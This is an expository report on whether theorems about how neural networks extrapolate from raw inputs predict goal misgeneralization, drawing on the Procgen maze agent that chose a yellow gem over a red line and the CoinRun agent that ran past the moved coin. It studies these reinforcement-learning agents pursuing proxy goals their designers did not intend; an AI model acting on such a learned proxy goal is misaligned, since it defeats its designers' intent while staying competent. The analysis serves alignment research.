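# Do theorems about how neural networks extrapolate from raw inputs say anything about learned goals when meaning shifts?

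## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit examples or earn a reward. An extrapolation theorem is a theorem about what a trained network outputs on inputs that could not have occurred in training. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Both subjects concern behaviour away from the training data. Whether the theorems help predict goal misgeneralization depends on what "away from the training data" means, and researchers measure it differently in the two fields.

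### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of the failure. One of them uses a maze from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games in which a program generates new levels so that an agent cannot rely on memorised moves. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in the maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), who later worked from the same code, report in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that reaching the line earned 10 points, ended the episode and was the only source of reward. Layout and background texture also varied from level to level, and the mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells.

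For the test, Langosco and colleagues removed the yellow line and put a yellow gem and a red diagonal line at random places in each maze. The agent could match its training target in colour or shape, but not both. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which the only way to the gem led through the red line. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but success if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training mazes are consistent with both goals.

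The 89% needs some care because the program shrinks each 512 × 512 picture to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the shrinking made line objects disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so in some test runs the agent may have had only a gem to look at. They also noticed that the line and the gem were slightly different yellows. They built a simplified 5 × 5 maze without these differences, and the first agent they trained on it still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So the preference is real, but in larger experiments they traced it to individual colour channels and found that it can change with the random seed.

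Suppose that before the test, someone had a theorem about this network as a function of its input pixels. Could they have used it to predict that the agent would go for the gem?

### The network as a function of pixels

Each frame reaches the network as three 64 × 64 grids of numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, which together form a vector x of 12,288 numbers. The space of all such vectors is the raw input space, whose coordinates are the values the network receives, before any learned processing. The network outputs 15 numbers, one score (a "logit") for each available action, though only the four direction moves do anything in the maze. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent draws its move from those. The network has no memory of earlier frames, so the current frame alone determines the probabilities. Mathematically, the agent is a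 function f from 12,288 numbers to 15.

On this view, a complete description of f would have answered the question. One could compute the move probabilities in the first frame of a test maze, step the maze forward, and repeat until the agent reaches an object. But extrapolation theorems have hypotheses, many of which concern where x lies relative to the training support, the set of inputs that can occur under the training distribution. The test frames lie outside the support because no training maze held a gem or a red line, but in pixel coordinates they are barely outside it. Every pixel value is still between 0 and 255, and the same generator produces the walls and textures. In a 25 × 25 maze a cell is less than three pixels wide, so each swapped object affects only a few dozen of the 12,288 input values.

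Several of the theorems instead concern inputs along a ray, the set of all positive multiples tv of a fixed direction v. If v is a maze frame and t is 10, every pixel value is multiplied by ten, which pushes the bright ones far past 255, to values that no screen displays. Some proofs establish that certain networks settle into straight-line behaviour far out along such a ray, much farther out than a maze image containing a red line.

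We can also look for the change in the network's learned representation, the vector of internal activations φ(x) that the early layers compute from x. The later layers compute the action scores from φ(x) alone. In the maze agent, a shared stack of convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters all over the image) computes φ(x). One small network then uses it to produce the action scores, and another uses it to estimate future reward. Distances in φ need not follow distances in pixels. If training has made φ sensitive to colour at the goal square, a yellow and a red line may be far apart in φ even though they differ in only a few raw coordinates, while two mazes with different backgrounds may be close together.

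### Kernel regression and very wide networks

One theoretical setting allows an exact formula for what a trained network outputs, and it uses kernel regression. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input x from n training inputs x₁ to xₙ with target values y₁ to yₙ by a weighted sum of similarities:

f(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + … + αₙ k(x, xₙ), where α = H⁻¹y.

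Here H is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs. Multiplying by its inverse sets the weights so that the formula reproduces every training target.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced the kernel of that name, which links kernel regression to neural networks, and *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave a sharper proof of the link. When a network with random initial parameters is trained on squared error by gradient descent in infinitely small steps, the vector u of its current outputs on the training inputs changes at the rate −H(t)(u − y). Entry (i, j) of H(t) is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs at xᵢ and xⱼ with respect to the parameters, so two inputs are similar if the same small adjustments to the parameters move the network's outputs on both. In an ordinary network, this similarity changes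 during training. As the layers get wider, each parameter needs to move proportionately less to fit the data, and in the limit H(t) stays constant. The equation is then the one that governs kernel regression, and if the outputs start at zero, its end point is the formula above. Arora and colleagues proved the equivalence for sufficiently wide networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero.

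This limit is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Two of its properties matter for the maze. The formula holds at any input, including inputs with perfectly ordinary pixel values, so it does not share the restriction of the ray theorems to distant points. And the similarity function owes nothing to the training data: the architecture and the distribution of starting parameters fix it in advance. A network in this regime would score moves in the gem maze by how much the new frame resembles old ones, and no amount of reward for reaching yellow objects would teach it a new sense of resemblance. (The actual maze agent learned from reward, on data that changed as its own behaviour changed, so the theorem for squared error on a fixed dataset would not apply to it literally even at infinite width.)

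For image classification, this regime is not too far from real networks. Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel for an 11-layer convolutional network and got 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That is about 6% below the corresponding finite network trained without some common aids. The regime lacks feature learning, meaning training that changes the representation itself. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, within a broad family of ways of scaling a network as it widens, each infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. It also compares word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. The kernel limit's embeddings are essentially random, while a feature-learning network separates the names of American cities from the names of states.

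The difference also appears on small abstract tasks. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks had to judge whether two symbols were the same. Those with strong feature learning reached the best attainable accuracy once they had trained on enough symbols, while those close to the kernel limit relied on statistical associations and needed a lot of data. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a different definition of features, under which they evolve even in the kernel regime. But even under that paper's account, φ in the sense of hidden activations stays random and fixed in a one-hidden-layer network in that regime.

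### Shifts of meaning

In the maze, the relation between colour, shape and reward changed between training and test. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" led to the same moves in every training level but to different moves in the test. A semantic shift is a change like this between training and deployment in the task-relevant meaning of inputs, whether or not the coordinates leave their usual range. CoinRun, another game from Langosco and colleagues, is an even purer case because its test levels contained no new kinds of object. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training but at a random place in the test, and the agent generally ran past it to the end.

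*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states the same idea formally, without reference to pixels. A proxy goal is one that earns high reward in training but differs from the true goal elsewhere. A shift is "proxy-distinguishing" when the true goal and a proxy goal agree on most training levels but differ on most deployment levels.

Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs use "semantic shift" more narrowly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), defines it as a change in the distribution of labels, typically because new classes appear. The survey contrasts this with covariate shift, in which the inputs change (from photographs to sketches, for example) but the set of labels stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. These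 terms fit the yellow-line maze badly. A gem would count as a new class and a red line as an old class in a new colour, but what matters is which one the agent chooses. The moved coin would not count as a semantic shift. From here on, this report uses the term in the broad sense.

### What it takes to have the wrong goal

The maze agent is a list of numbers that maps frames to scores, so we need to say what it means for such a thing to have a goal. Langosco and colleagues take their account from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which distinguishes two ways of describing the same system. A device description gives the mapping from inputs to outputs directly, while an agent description names a function that the system optimises. The device description is much better for a falling stone, and the two are about equally simple for a thermostat. The paper's most useful example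 here is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, since it too only reacts to its input. It can be described as an enormous table of apparently arbitrary weights, or more simply as an agent that tries to win at Go.

Langosco and colleagues make this into a test. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of states and actions in one episode. Assign prior probabilities η to possible reward functions R and to possible devices d (fixed policies), and compute how probable τ is under each mixture:

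p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. The behavioural objective is the reward function that best explains those trajectories, and the intended objective is the one the designers trained the agent on. In the maze, the behavioural objective would be something like "reach the yellow object".

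They tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid. Under it, a walker that always headed for the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as a walker that headed for the true goal. A walker that wandered at random until it hit a memorised path had a probability of 0.07. The definition separated these cases as intended, but the walkers followed scripts, and the paper acknowledges that the computation becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over rewards is hard to define. They calculated no mixtures for the maze agent, and inferred the hypothesis "reach the yellow object" from its behaviour.

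*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition: the model must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, in the sense that a little further tuning would get it there. The maze case then counts as goal misgeneralization only if brief retraining would get the agent to reach red lines. Neither this definition nor the one by Langosco and colleagues requires an internal representation of a goal. Under the criterion in *Discovering Agents* (2022), a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it does not adapt when the consequences of its actions change; the agent is the training process that produced it. The definition by Langosco and colleagues is the most convenient here because it starts from trajectories, which the network's outputs help to generate. The difficulty it reveals is that a theorem about f concerns the network under its device description,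 while a goal belongs to the agent description.

### Three positions

The coverage view holds that the theorems extend to goals because they extend to every input. The LessWrong post *alignment as function fitting* gives a version of the starting point, arguing that alignment problems often come down to extrapolating outside the training data, for linear regression and complex AI models alike. The argument continues that the policy is a function of raw inputs. Together with the environment, it determines how probable each trajectory is, and the behavioural objective is whatever reward best explains the trajectories. So anyone who knows the function everywhere knows the goal. This argument seems sound to me only if the theorems give the function's values at the inputs in question, for networks trained as real agents are.

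According to the silence view, these theorems are no help with learned goals because the shift that matters happens in the learned representation. The gem maze is an ordinary point in pixel space, so a theorem about distant points has no bearing on it. This argument is persuasive against the ray theorems. The kernel formula also holds at ordinary points, so the argument against it needs a further premise that real agents learn features and therefore fall outside the formula's assumptions.

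On the restatement view, the complaint about pixels is correct, but the theorems might be repaired. The later layers of a network form a network that takes φ(x) as input, so a theorem about raw inputs might also hold with φ(x) in place of x. The theorem would then apply to a change of meaning, provided that the change moved φ(x) away from its training values. Whether it applies in the maze is an empirical question. A red line would have to move φ(x) outside the values that training frames produced, and the later layers would have to meet the theorem's assumptions, even though φ was changing while they trained.

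## What the theorems about raw inputs prove

The coverage, silence and restatement views disagree about how far the theorems apply, which depends on the theorems' hypotheses. The oldest result considered here needs no assumption about training because it follows from the arithmetic of a ReLU network.

### The outer regions of a ReLU network

On any given input, each ReLU unit is either on (passing a positive number through) or off. Once we fix which units are on, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, so the whole network is a single affine map f(x) = Vx + a. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex region with flat sides. A finite network has finitely many patterns, so the raw input space divides into finitely many linear regions, each with its own V and a. The same is true of networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling.

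Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used these facts to prove a lemma that every ray eventually stays in one linear region. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change region only finitely many times.

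In a classifier with K classes, the score for class k at the point tv in the final region is t(Vₖ·v) + aₖ, where Vₖ is the k-th row of V. Each score changes at a constant rate as t grows, so if one score grows fastest, the gap between it and each of the others widens without limit. The softmax probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−gap)), summed over the other classes, so it tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, and the theorem's only assumption about the weights is that no region's V has two identical rows, since then two classes could tie for ever. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

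The theorem would also hold for a network with random weights. It doesn't determine which class the network will be confident in, since that depends on V in an outer region where there may be no training data. It also doesn't give the distance at which overconfidence appears, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They took images of uniform random noise and multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN), and 8.1 and 9.9 for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A training method they devised to penalise confidence on noise images raised the median to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digits and 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but left CIFAR-100 at 9.9. In every case, a large enough factor still produced overconfidence.

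By contrast, they proved that a network made of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points gives every class nearly equal probability far from all of those points. So a ReLU network's high confidence far from the training data comes from its architecture, and another architecture trained on the same data need not have it.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats the theorem with the same qualification, that a bounded domain rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Even so, Hein and colleagues found a result that no theorem predicted. When they projected their scaled-up noise back into the legal pixel range, the ordinary networks had more than 95% confidence on between 98.7% and 99.9% of these strange-looking images.

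### How quickly the network straightens

Hein and colleagues' lemma leaves open how far out a ray must go before it reaches its last region. It also relies on a finite number of regions, which an infinitely wide network in the NTK regime does not have. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result that covers this case and comes with a rate. They assume a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the NTK regime. Then for any direction v and any step h > 0,

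[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞,

where the slope β_v depends on the training data and on v. To bring the slope within ε of its limit, t need only be of order 1/ε.

The proof starts from the kernel formula. Any kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, which may be infinitely long, and kernel regression is equivalent to finding the linear function of those features that fits all the training points with the smallest coefficients. For a two-layer ReLU network, the features come from random vectors w. Each w contributes the features x and w·x if w·x is at least zero, and zeros otherwise.

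To allow for a bias term, the proof appends a 1 to every input, so the point tv becomes (tv, 1). This vector has the same direction as (v, 1/t), which turns towards (v, 0) as t grows, and the remaining angle is roughly proportional to 1/t. A switch can still flip only if its boundary lies within that angle, so the share of such switches also shrinks like 1/t. The switches that can no longer flip contribute a function that is exactly linear in t. Those that flip between t and t + h have features of size about t, but they are so few that their effect on the slope is only about 1/(t + h).

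Xu and colleagues then tested ordinary finite networks, with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512, on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training support to about ten times its radius beyond, and fitted a straight line. According to the main text, R², the share of variation that the line explains, was always above 0.99. The appendix gives a safer figure, that R² was above 0.99 for more than 96% of the results. A pure quadratic over the same stretch would score about 0.96, so an R² above 0.99 rules out a pure quadratic but not a slight curve. The networks' predictions mostly became close to linear as soon as the inputs left the training data, even though the networks were outside the NTK regime that the proof requires.

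So these networks can be accurate far from the training data only if the target is nearly linear along each ray. They failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is linear along every ray from the origin, though not linear overall.

The choice of unit also affects extrapolation. Networks with tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, extrapolated a tanh target well if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers.

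### When a straight line is correct

When the target is linear, g(x) = β·x, with d input coordinates, 2d training examples can be enough to learn it exactly. Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues shows that if the training examples include d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives, a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the NTK regime learns f(x) = β·x for every x.

The training set includes the negatives because a ReLU network uses different switches on the two sides of the origin. With a single input coordinate, no bias term, and only positive training inputs, the switches that turn on for negative inputs never affect the training error. The smallest-coefficient solution therefore sets their coefficients to zero, and the network outputs 0 for every negative input whatever the slope of the target. With the negatives included, any switch that is off for a training vector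 is on for its opposite, so each switch receives d independent examples. The proof shows that the smallest-coefficient solution then gives every switch the same combined coefficient, 2β. Any input turns on half of the switches, so the output is ½ · 2β·x, which is the target. Xu and colleagues checked this by computing the kernel exactly on 100 rotated training sets of this kind. The test error was zero to machine precision, although they note that reproducing this requires one particular implementation of the kernel.

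Real training data won't be a perfect set of 2d vectors, so Theorem 2 gives a looser condition. The support of the training distribution must contain a connected set that includes some positive multiple of every non-zero vector. A box around the origin meets this condition. Under the same assumptions about the network, f(x) then converges in probability to β·x as the number of examples n grows. Xu and colleagues prove this by dividing the examples into blocks of 2d. Each block has some chance of landing close to a rescaled version of the ideal set, so the probability that every block misses is at most δ^⌊n/2d⌋ for some δ below 1. Training sets that are close to each other give similar kernels and therefore similar predictions.

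The experimental results matched the theory. Ordinary networks extrapolated linear targets with small error when training inputs covered all directions. The error was much larger when Xu and colleagues fixed one coordinate at 0.1 or restricted some coordinates to only positive or only negative values. Covering all directions is a demanding condition, and whether images ever meet it is a separate question.

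Xu and colleagues suggest that the theorem helps explain why spurious correlations do damage. If camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from the training data, and the theorem's condition fails. This argument applies only if the restatement view is right, because "camel" and "desert" are not coordinates of the raw input space. If that view is right, the argument could also apply to the maze, where yellow gems and red lines were missing combinations.

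### Drift towards the best constant answer

Some of the measurements by Hein and colleagues point away from overconfidence. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average top-class confidence of 0.949 on test photographs, but only 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on unscaled noise images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this is part of a broader pattern. As inputs become less familiar, predictions drift towards the one answer that would be best if the network had to ignore its input,

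c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where L is the training loss and the yᵢ are the N training labels. They call this the optimal constant solution. Its form depends on the loss. For classification with cross-entropy, the standard loss for class probabilities, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for squared error it is the average label. If the network predicts a mean and a spread, it is the overall mean with a wide spread.

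They found the drift on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with three loss functions and with both convolutional and transformer networks. The test inputs differed from the training inputs in ways that included sketches instead of photographs, skin images from a different country, reviews by different customers, and added noise or blur. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a separate classifier could learn to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The more easily it could, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant.

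For images, that classifier worked on the activations of another network, pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). These experiments therefore already measured unfamiliarity as a distance in a learned representation, although not that of the network under test. Kang and colleagues also assume throughout that the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same, and they note that the distance from the constant is informative only if the mix of labels also stays about the same.

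Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's internal activations. The network multiplies the activations at layer i, φᵢ(x), by a weight matrix Wᵢ and then adds a bias vector. In trained networks, φᵢ(x) for familiar inputs lies mostly in the few directions to which Wᵢ responds strongly. For rotated digits and noisy photographs, more of φᵢ(x) lay outside those directions, so the product Wᵢφᵢ(x) was smaller. This shrinkage compounded through the later layers until the biases dominated the output. Kang and colleagues then computed the network's output with the activations at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant. The same pattern appeared in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and other renditions.

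The drift has exceptions. On adversarial digits, which an attacker alters slightly to cause mistakes, activations were larger than on normal digits and predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the faces were blurry, but with impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels) it predicted higher and higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input can strongly activate a learned feature and lead the network to a definite wrong answer instead of a cautious one.

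The proof covers a simplified case: deep ReLU networks without bias terms, two classes labelled −1 and +1, the exponential loss e^(−y·f(x)), and inputs of length at most 1. Training is gradient flow, meaning gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that this training tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. It had also shown that in deep, wide networks such weights are close to low rank, so each matrix responds strongly to very few directions.

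Kang and colleagues build on this to single out one direction per layer. If, at any layer, the activations of unfamiliar inputs have on average a component of at most ε along that direction, the average size of the output is at most about

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L)),

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. A companion result shows that the average activations on training data stay large.

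As L grows, the second term of the bound tends to 1, the same margin that the theorem assumes on the training examples, so the output need not be small even when ε = 0. The experiments therefore provide better evidence for the shrinkage than the theorem does. A separate result, about the constant itself, shows that if the network has one bias term in its final layer, training drives that bias to be proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the best constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

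### Reconciling the drift with linear growth

One family of results has predictions settling near a constant, and the other has them growing without limit. Both can hold because they move the input in different ways. Rotating a digit rearranges its pixels and barely changes the length of the input vector, whereas moving along a ray changes only the length. Suppose a network computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.5 for the inputs of interest, and the best constant prediction is 0.5. The input (0, 1) gives 0.6, which is close to the constant because the network hardly responds to x₂. The input (0, 100) gives 10.5. The output is linear along the whole ray, but the slope is so small that the bias is the larger term until x₂ reaches 5.

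The simplified networks in Kang and colleagues' proof also grow linearly along every ray from the origin on which their output is not zero. They are ReLU networks without biases, so multiplying the input by a positive t multiplies the output by t. The theorem is consistent with this growth because it covers only inputs of length 1. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows both behaviours. It is less confident on noise than on photographs, but its confidence reaches 99.9% once the noise is about eight times as strong.

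*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) offers another reconciliation. It attributes the drift to softmax outputs, which cannot exceed 1, to normalisation layers, which keep activations bounded, and to high-dimensional inputs. It restricts the claim of unlimited divergence to regression networks without normalisation. The point about dimension seems right, but the other two explain less. A softmax output cannot diverge, but under Hein and colleagues' theorem it approaches certainty in one class, which is usually far from the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends in networks with no normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation.

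Rocha and colleagues also note that a network that falls back on the training average is no more correct than one that diverges, and that its plausible, middling answer may raise less suspicion.

### Smooth units and smooth targets

Much of this theory is about ReLU, whereas many current transformers use GELU, a smooth relative. A GELU unit multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, so it grows linearly for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues reported that a GELU network generally diverges in both directions, even though each unit flattens in one.

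They trained a network with one input and one hidden layer of 64 GELU units on f(x) = x² over the interval from −3 to 3. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and grew towards the right, while the other 30 had negative ones and grew towards the left. The network's slope settled at +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it output about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000. Across widths from 4 to 128, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. In the other network, the worst fit at its width, every input weight ended up positive, so its left side levelled off. A comparable network of sigmoid units, which saturate in both directions, levelled off near 20 and 23. These measurements on tiny, single-input networks suggest that straight-line growth is not peculiar to ReLU, but they don't show how quickly large GELU networks straighten.

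Rocha and colleagues identify two conditions for a network of piecewise-linear units to extrapolate correctly. The target must be piecewise linear, and the training data must contain all of the target's corners. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero therefore recovers |x| and extends it beyond that interval with almost no error. Such a network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data on three teeth does not determine the other forty-seven.

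*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, submitted on 30 September 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee for smooth targets. Standard results bound a model's error on test data by its error on training data plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. For inputs drawn uniformly from the cube [0, 1]^d in training and [0, 1 + δ]^d in testing, the usual distance is about δ√d. The maze agent has 12,288 inputs, so √d is about 111 and even a small δ makes the bound uninformative. Collecting more training data does not reduce the penalty.

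Adcock and colleagues avoid the penalty by assuming more about the target. It must be holomorphic, which roughly means that a convergent power series describes it around every point, even when the inputs take complex values. Training inputs come uniformly from the box [−1, 1] in each coordinate, and test inputs may follow any distribution on a larger box [−ωᵢ, ωᵢ], including one that lies entirely outside the training support. A number bᵢ describes how rough the target is in coordinate i, and ε is an overall budget. If every ωᵢ equals the same ω, the condition is that the bᵢ fall off quickly enough and that

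(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) Σ bᵢ < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1),

for some p between 0 and 1. Then, without noise, the largest error on the larger box shrinks like (m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) in the number m of training examples, apart from a negligible term for neural networks.

With p = ½, the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/m. Making the box 10% wider then requires 2.8 Σ bᵢ < ε, and doubling its width requires 51 Σ bᵢ < ε, so doubling requires a target about eighteen times smoother by this measure. If the target depends less and less on later coordinates, the box can extend further and further in those directions, hence the paper's phrase "blessing of high dimensionality".

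The theorem covers networks with tanh units whose size depends on m and on the width of the box, and it applies to whichever network in that family minimises the squared training error. It does not address whether gradient descent finds such a network. The paper also reports experiments in which ordinary networks improved steadily with more data under large shifts, on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on fluid flow. These physical quantities vary smoothly. The best move in a maze is a less promising target, because opening one wall can reverse it while changing only a few pixels.

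### The hypotheses side by side

The table gives the setting in which each theorem holds. In the training column, "any weights" means the conclusion does not depend on how the network got its parameters.

| Result | Architecture | Loss | Training regime and target | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues: confidence tends to 1 | ReLU classifier of any depth, no identical rows in any region's V | None required | Any weights | Unlimited scaling along almost every ray |
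| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 1: output becomes linear | Two-layer ReLU | Squared | NTK regime, any target | Unlimited scaling along any ray |
| Xu and colleagues, Lemma 1: exact recovery | Two-layer ReLU | Squared | NTK regime, linear target, training set contains 2d special examples | Any input |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 2: recovery in the limit | Two-layer ReLU | Squared | NTK regime, linear target, support meets every direction, n → ∞ | Any input |
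| Kang and colleagues: bound on output size | Deep, wide ReLU without biases | Exponential | Gradient flow to a smallest-weight solution, two classes | Inputs of length at most 1 whose activations miss one direction at some layer |
| Adcock and colleagues: error shrinks with more data | Tanh networks of prescribed size | Squared | Any minimiser of training error, holomorphic target | Any distribution on a larger box |

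## From network outputs to goals

Suppose one of these theorems holds exactly for a trained agent. Its action scores then follow straight lines far along a ray in input space, or settle near a constant as inputs become less familiar. To make a claim about the agent's goal, we also have to work out which actions the scores lead to, how those actions combine into behaviour over an episode, and what objective could explain that behaviour.

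### From scores to a fixed action

The lemma of Hein and colleagues puts every ray in a single linear region from some distance onwards. Beyond that distance, a ReLU network's score for action a at the point tv is exactly m_a t + c_a, where the slope and the constant depend on the direction v. The lead of action a over action b is

(m_a − m_b)t + (c_a − c_b).

The difference between two actions' scores is a straight line in t, so it changes sign at most once. If the two scores have equal slopes, the action with the larger constant stays ahead. With K actions, each one can have the top score over at most one unbroken stretch of the ray, so the top action changes at most K − 1 times. The maze agent has 15 actions, so its top action changes at most 14 times, after which one action keeps the top score at every greater distance.

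For example, suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, with scores 0.5t + 3 and 0.8t. At t = 5 the scores are 5.5 and 4, so left leads. At t = 10 both scores are 8, and for all t > 10, right leads by 0.3(t − 10). If the agent samples its action from softmax probabilities, it goes right 95% of the time at t = 20 and 99.8% of the time at t = 30.

In the NTK regime the scores only approach straight lines, but the conclusion is nearly the same. Under the theorem of Xu and colleagues, the error in the slope shrinks like 1/t, so the error in the score grows to at most about log t along the ray. The gap between two scores with different limiting slopes grows like t, so it eventually exceeds that error. If the limiting slopes are equal, the theorem doesn't determine which action ends up with the higher score.

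Both arguments apply to one direction at a time. The slopes differ in other directions, so a different action may win there, and neither theorem identifies that action without the weights or the training data.

### Lost competence

Once the top action has settled, moving further along the ray doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose the inputs are a robot's sensor readings, and a larger t means an obstacle is approaching faster. Far enough out, the robot responds to a speed of 1,000 exactly as it does to 1,000,000. Drift towards the optimal constant is worse, because the direction of the ray stops mattering too. A maze agent whose scores had drifted all the way to that constant would have the same move probabilities at every junction, wherever the walls were.

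An agent with constant scores looks like one that has stopped functioning, not one with the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues count these two failures separately in CoinRun. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, while one that misses the coin but still reaches the end of the level has misgeneralized its goal. Langosco and colleagues also argue that goal misgeneralization can arise only if the training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. An agent with constant scores has no capabilities left, and a device description (a rule that ignores the input) fits it better than any goal. So the theorems seem mostly to describe inputs where it no longer makes sense to ask what the agent's goal is.

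An informal version of this argument appears in the forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*. It quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that gradient descent can make a model's behaviour intelligent only where training exercised it. The post conjectures that an agent trained on a well-chosen loss won't act intelligently in situations too unfamiliar for it to stay aligned. Several replies reject this. One points out that the machinery used in deployment must have been used in training, but need not serve the same goal in both. Another suggests that the abstractions behind good behaviour may fail sooner than those behind capabilities. The CoinRun agent, which still jumps its obstacles while ignoring the coin, supports the replies. Full drift to a constant is a stronger premise than Christiano's because it affects every output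 at once and leaves no part working.

Even a constant output can be useful, though. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a model either classifies a picture or abstains, with a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One model learned to predict the reward of each option by minimizing squared error, then chose the option with the highest prediction. On CIFAR-10, its optimal constant prediction is −3.5 for each of the ten classes (one chance in ten of +1, nine in ten of −4) and 0 for abstaining. This model abstained more often as Kang and colleagues added noise to the pictures. A standard classifier trained with cross-entropy almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training. The two models earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward predictor outperformed the classifier as the pictures became less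 familiar.

The rule "abstain when the scores have collapsed" describes the reward predictor's behaviour without a goal, though an observer might say the predictor had the goal of avoiding penalties. The designers' choice of rewards and loss made abstaining the default. Kang and colleagues left multi-step tasks, and agents trained by Q-learning or policy gradients, to future work.

### Brightness, direction and distance

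The argument from lost competence is weaker for rays than for constant outputs. Along a ray, the agent stops responding only to distance. It can still respond to direction, which in an image holds nearly all the information the agent needs. For example, doubling every pixel value in a maze frame moves the frame along a ray but leaves the walls, the agent and the goal where they were. A policy with one fixed action per direction could therefore still choose the right move in every frame.

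A ReLU network without biases always ranks actions in the same order at every brightness, because its outputs scale in proportion to its input. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) reports that such networks classified images about as accurately as ordinary ones, and that their accuracy stayed the same when the contrast fell, whereas ordinary networks generally lost accuracy. A maze agent without biases would therefore pursue the same goal, right or wrong, in frames a thousand times brighter as it did in ordinary light, with even less randomness in its moves.

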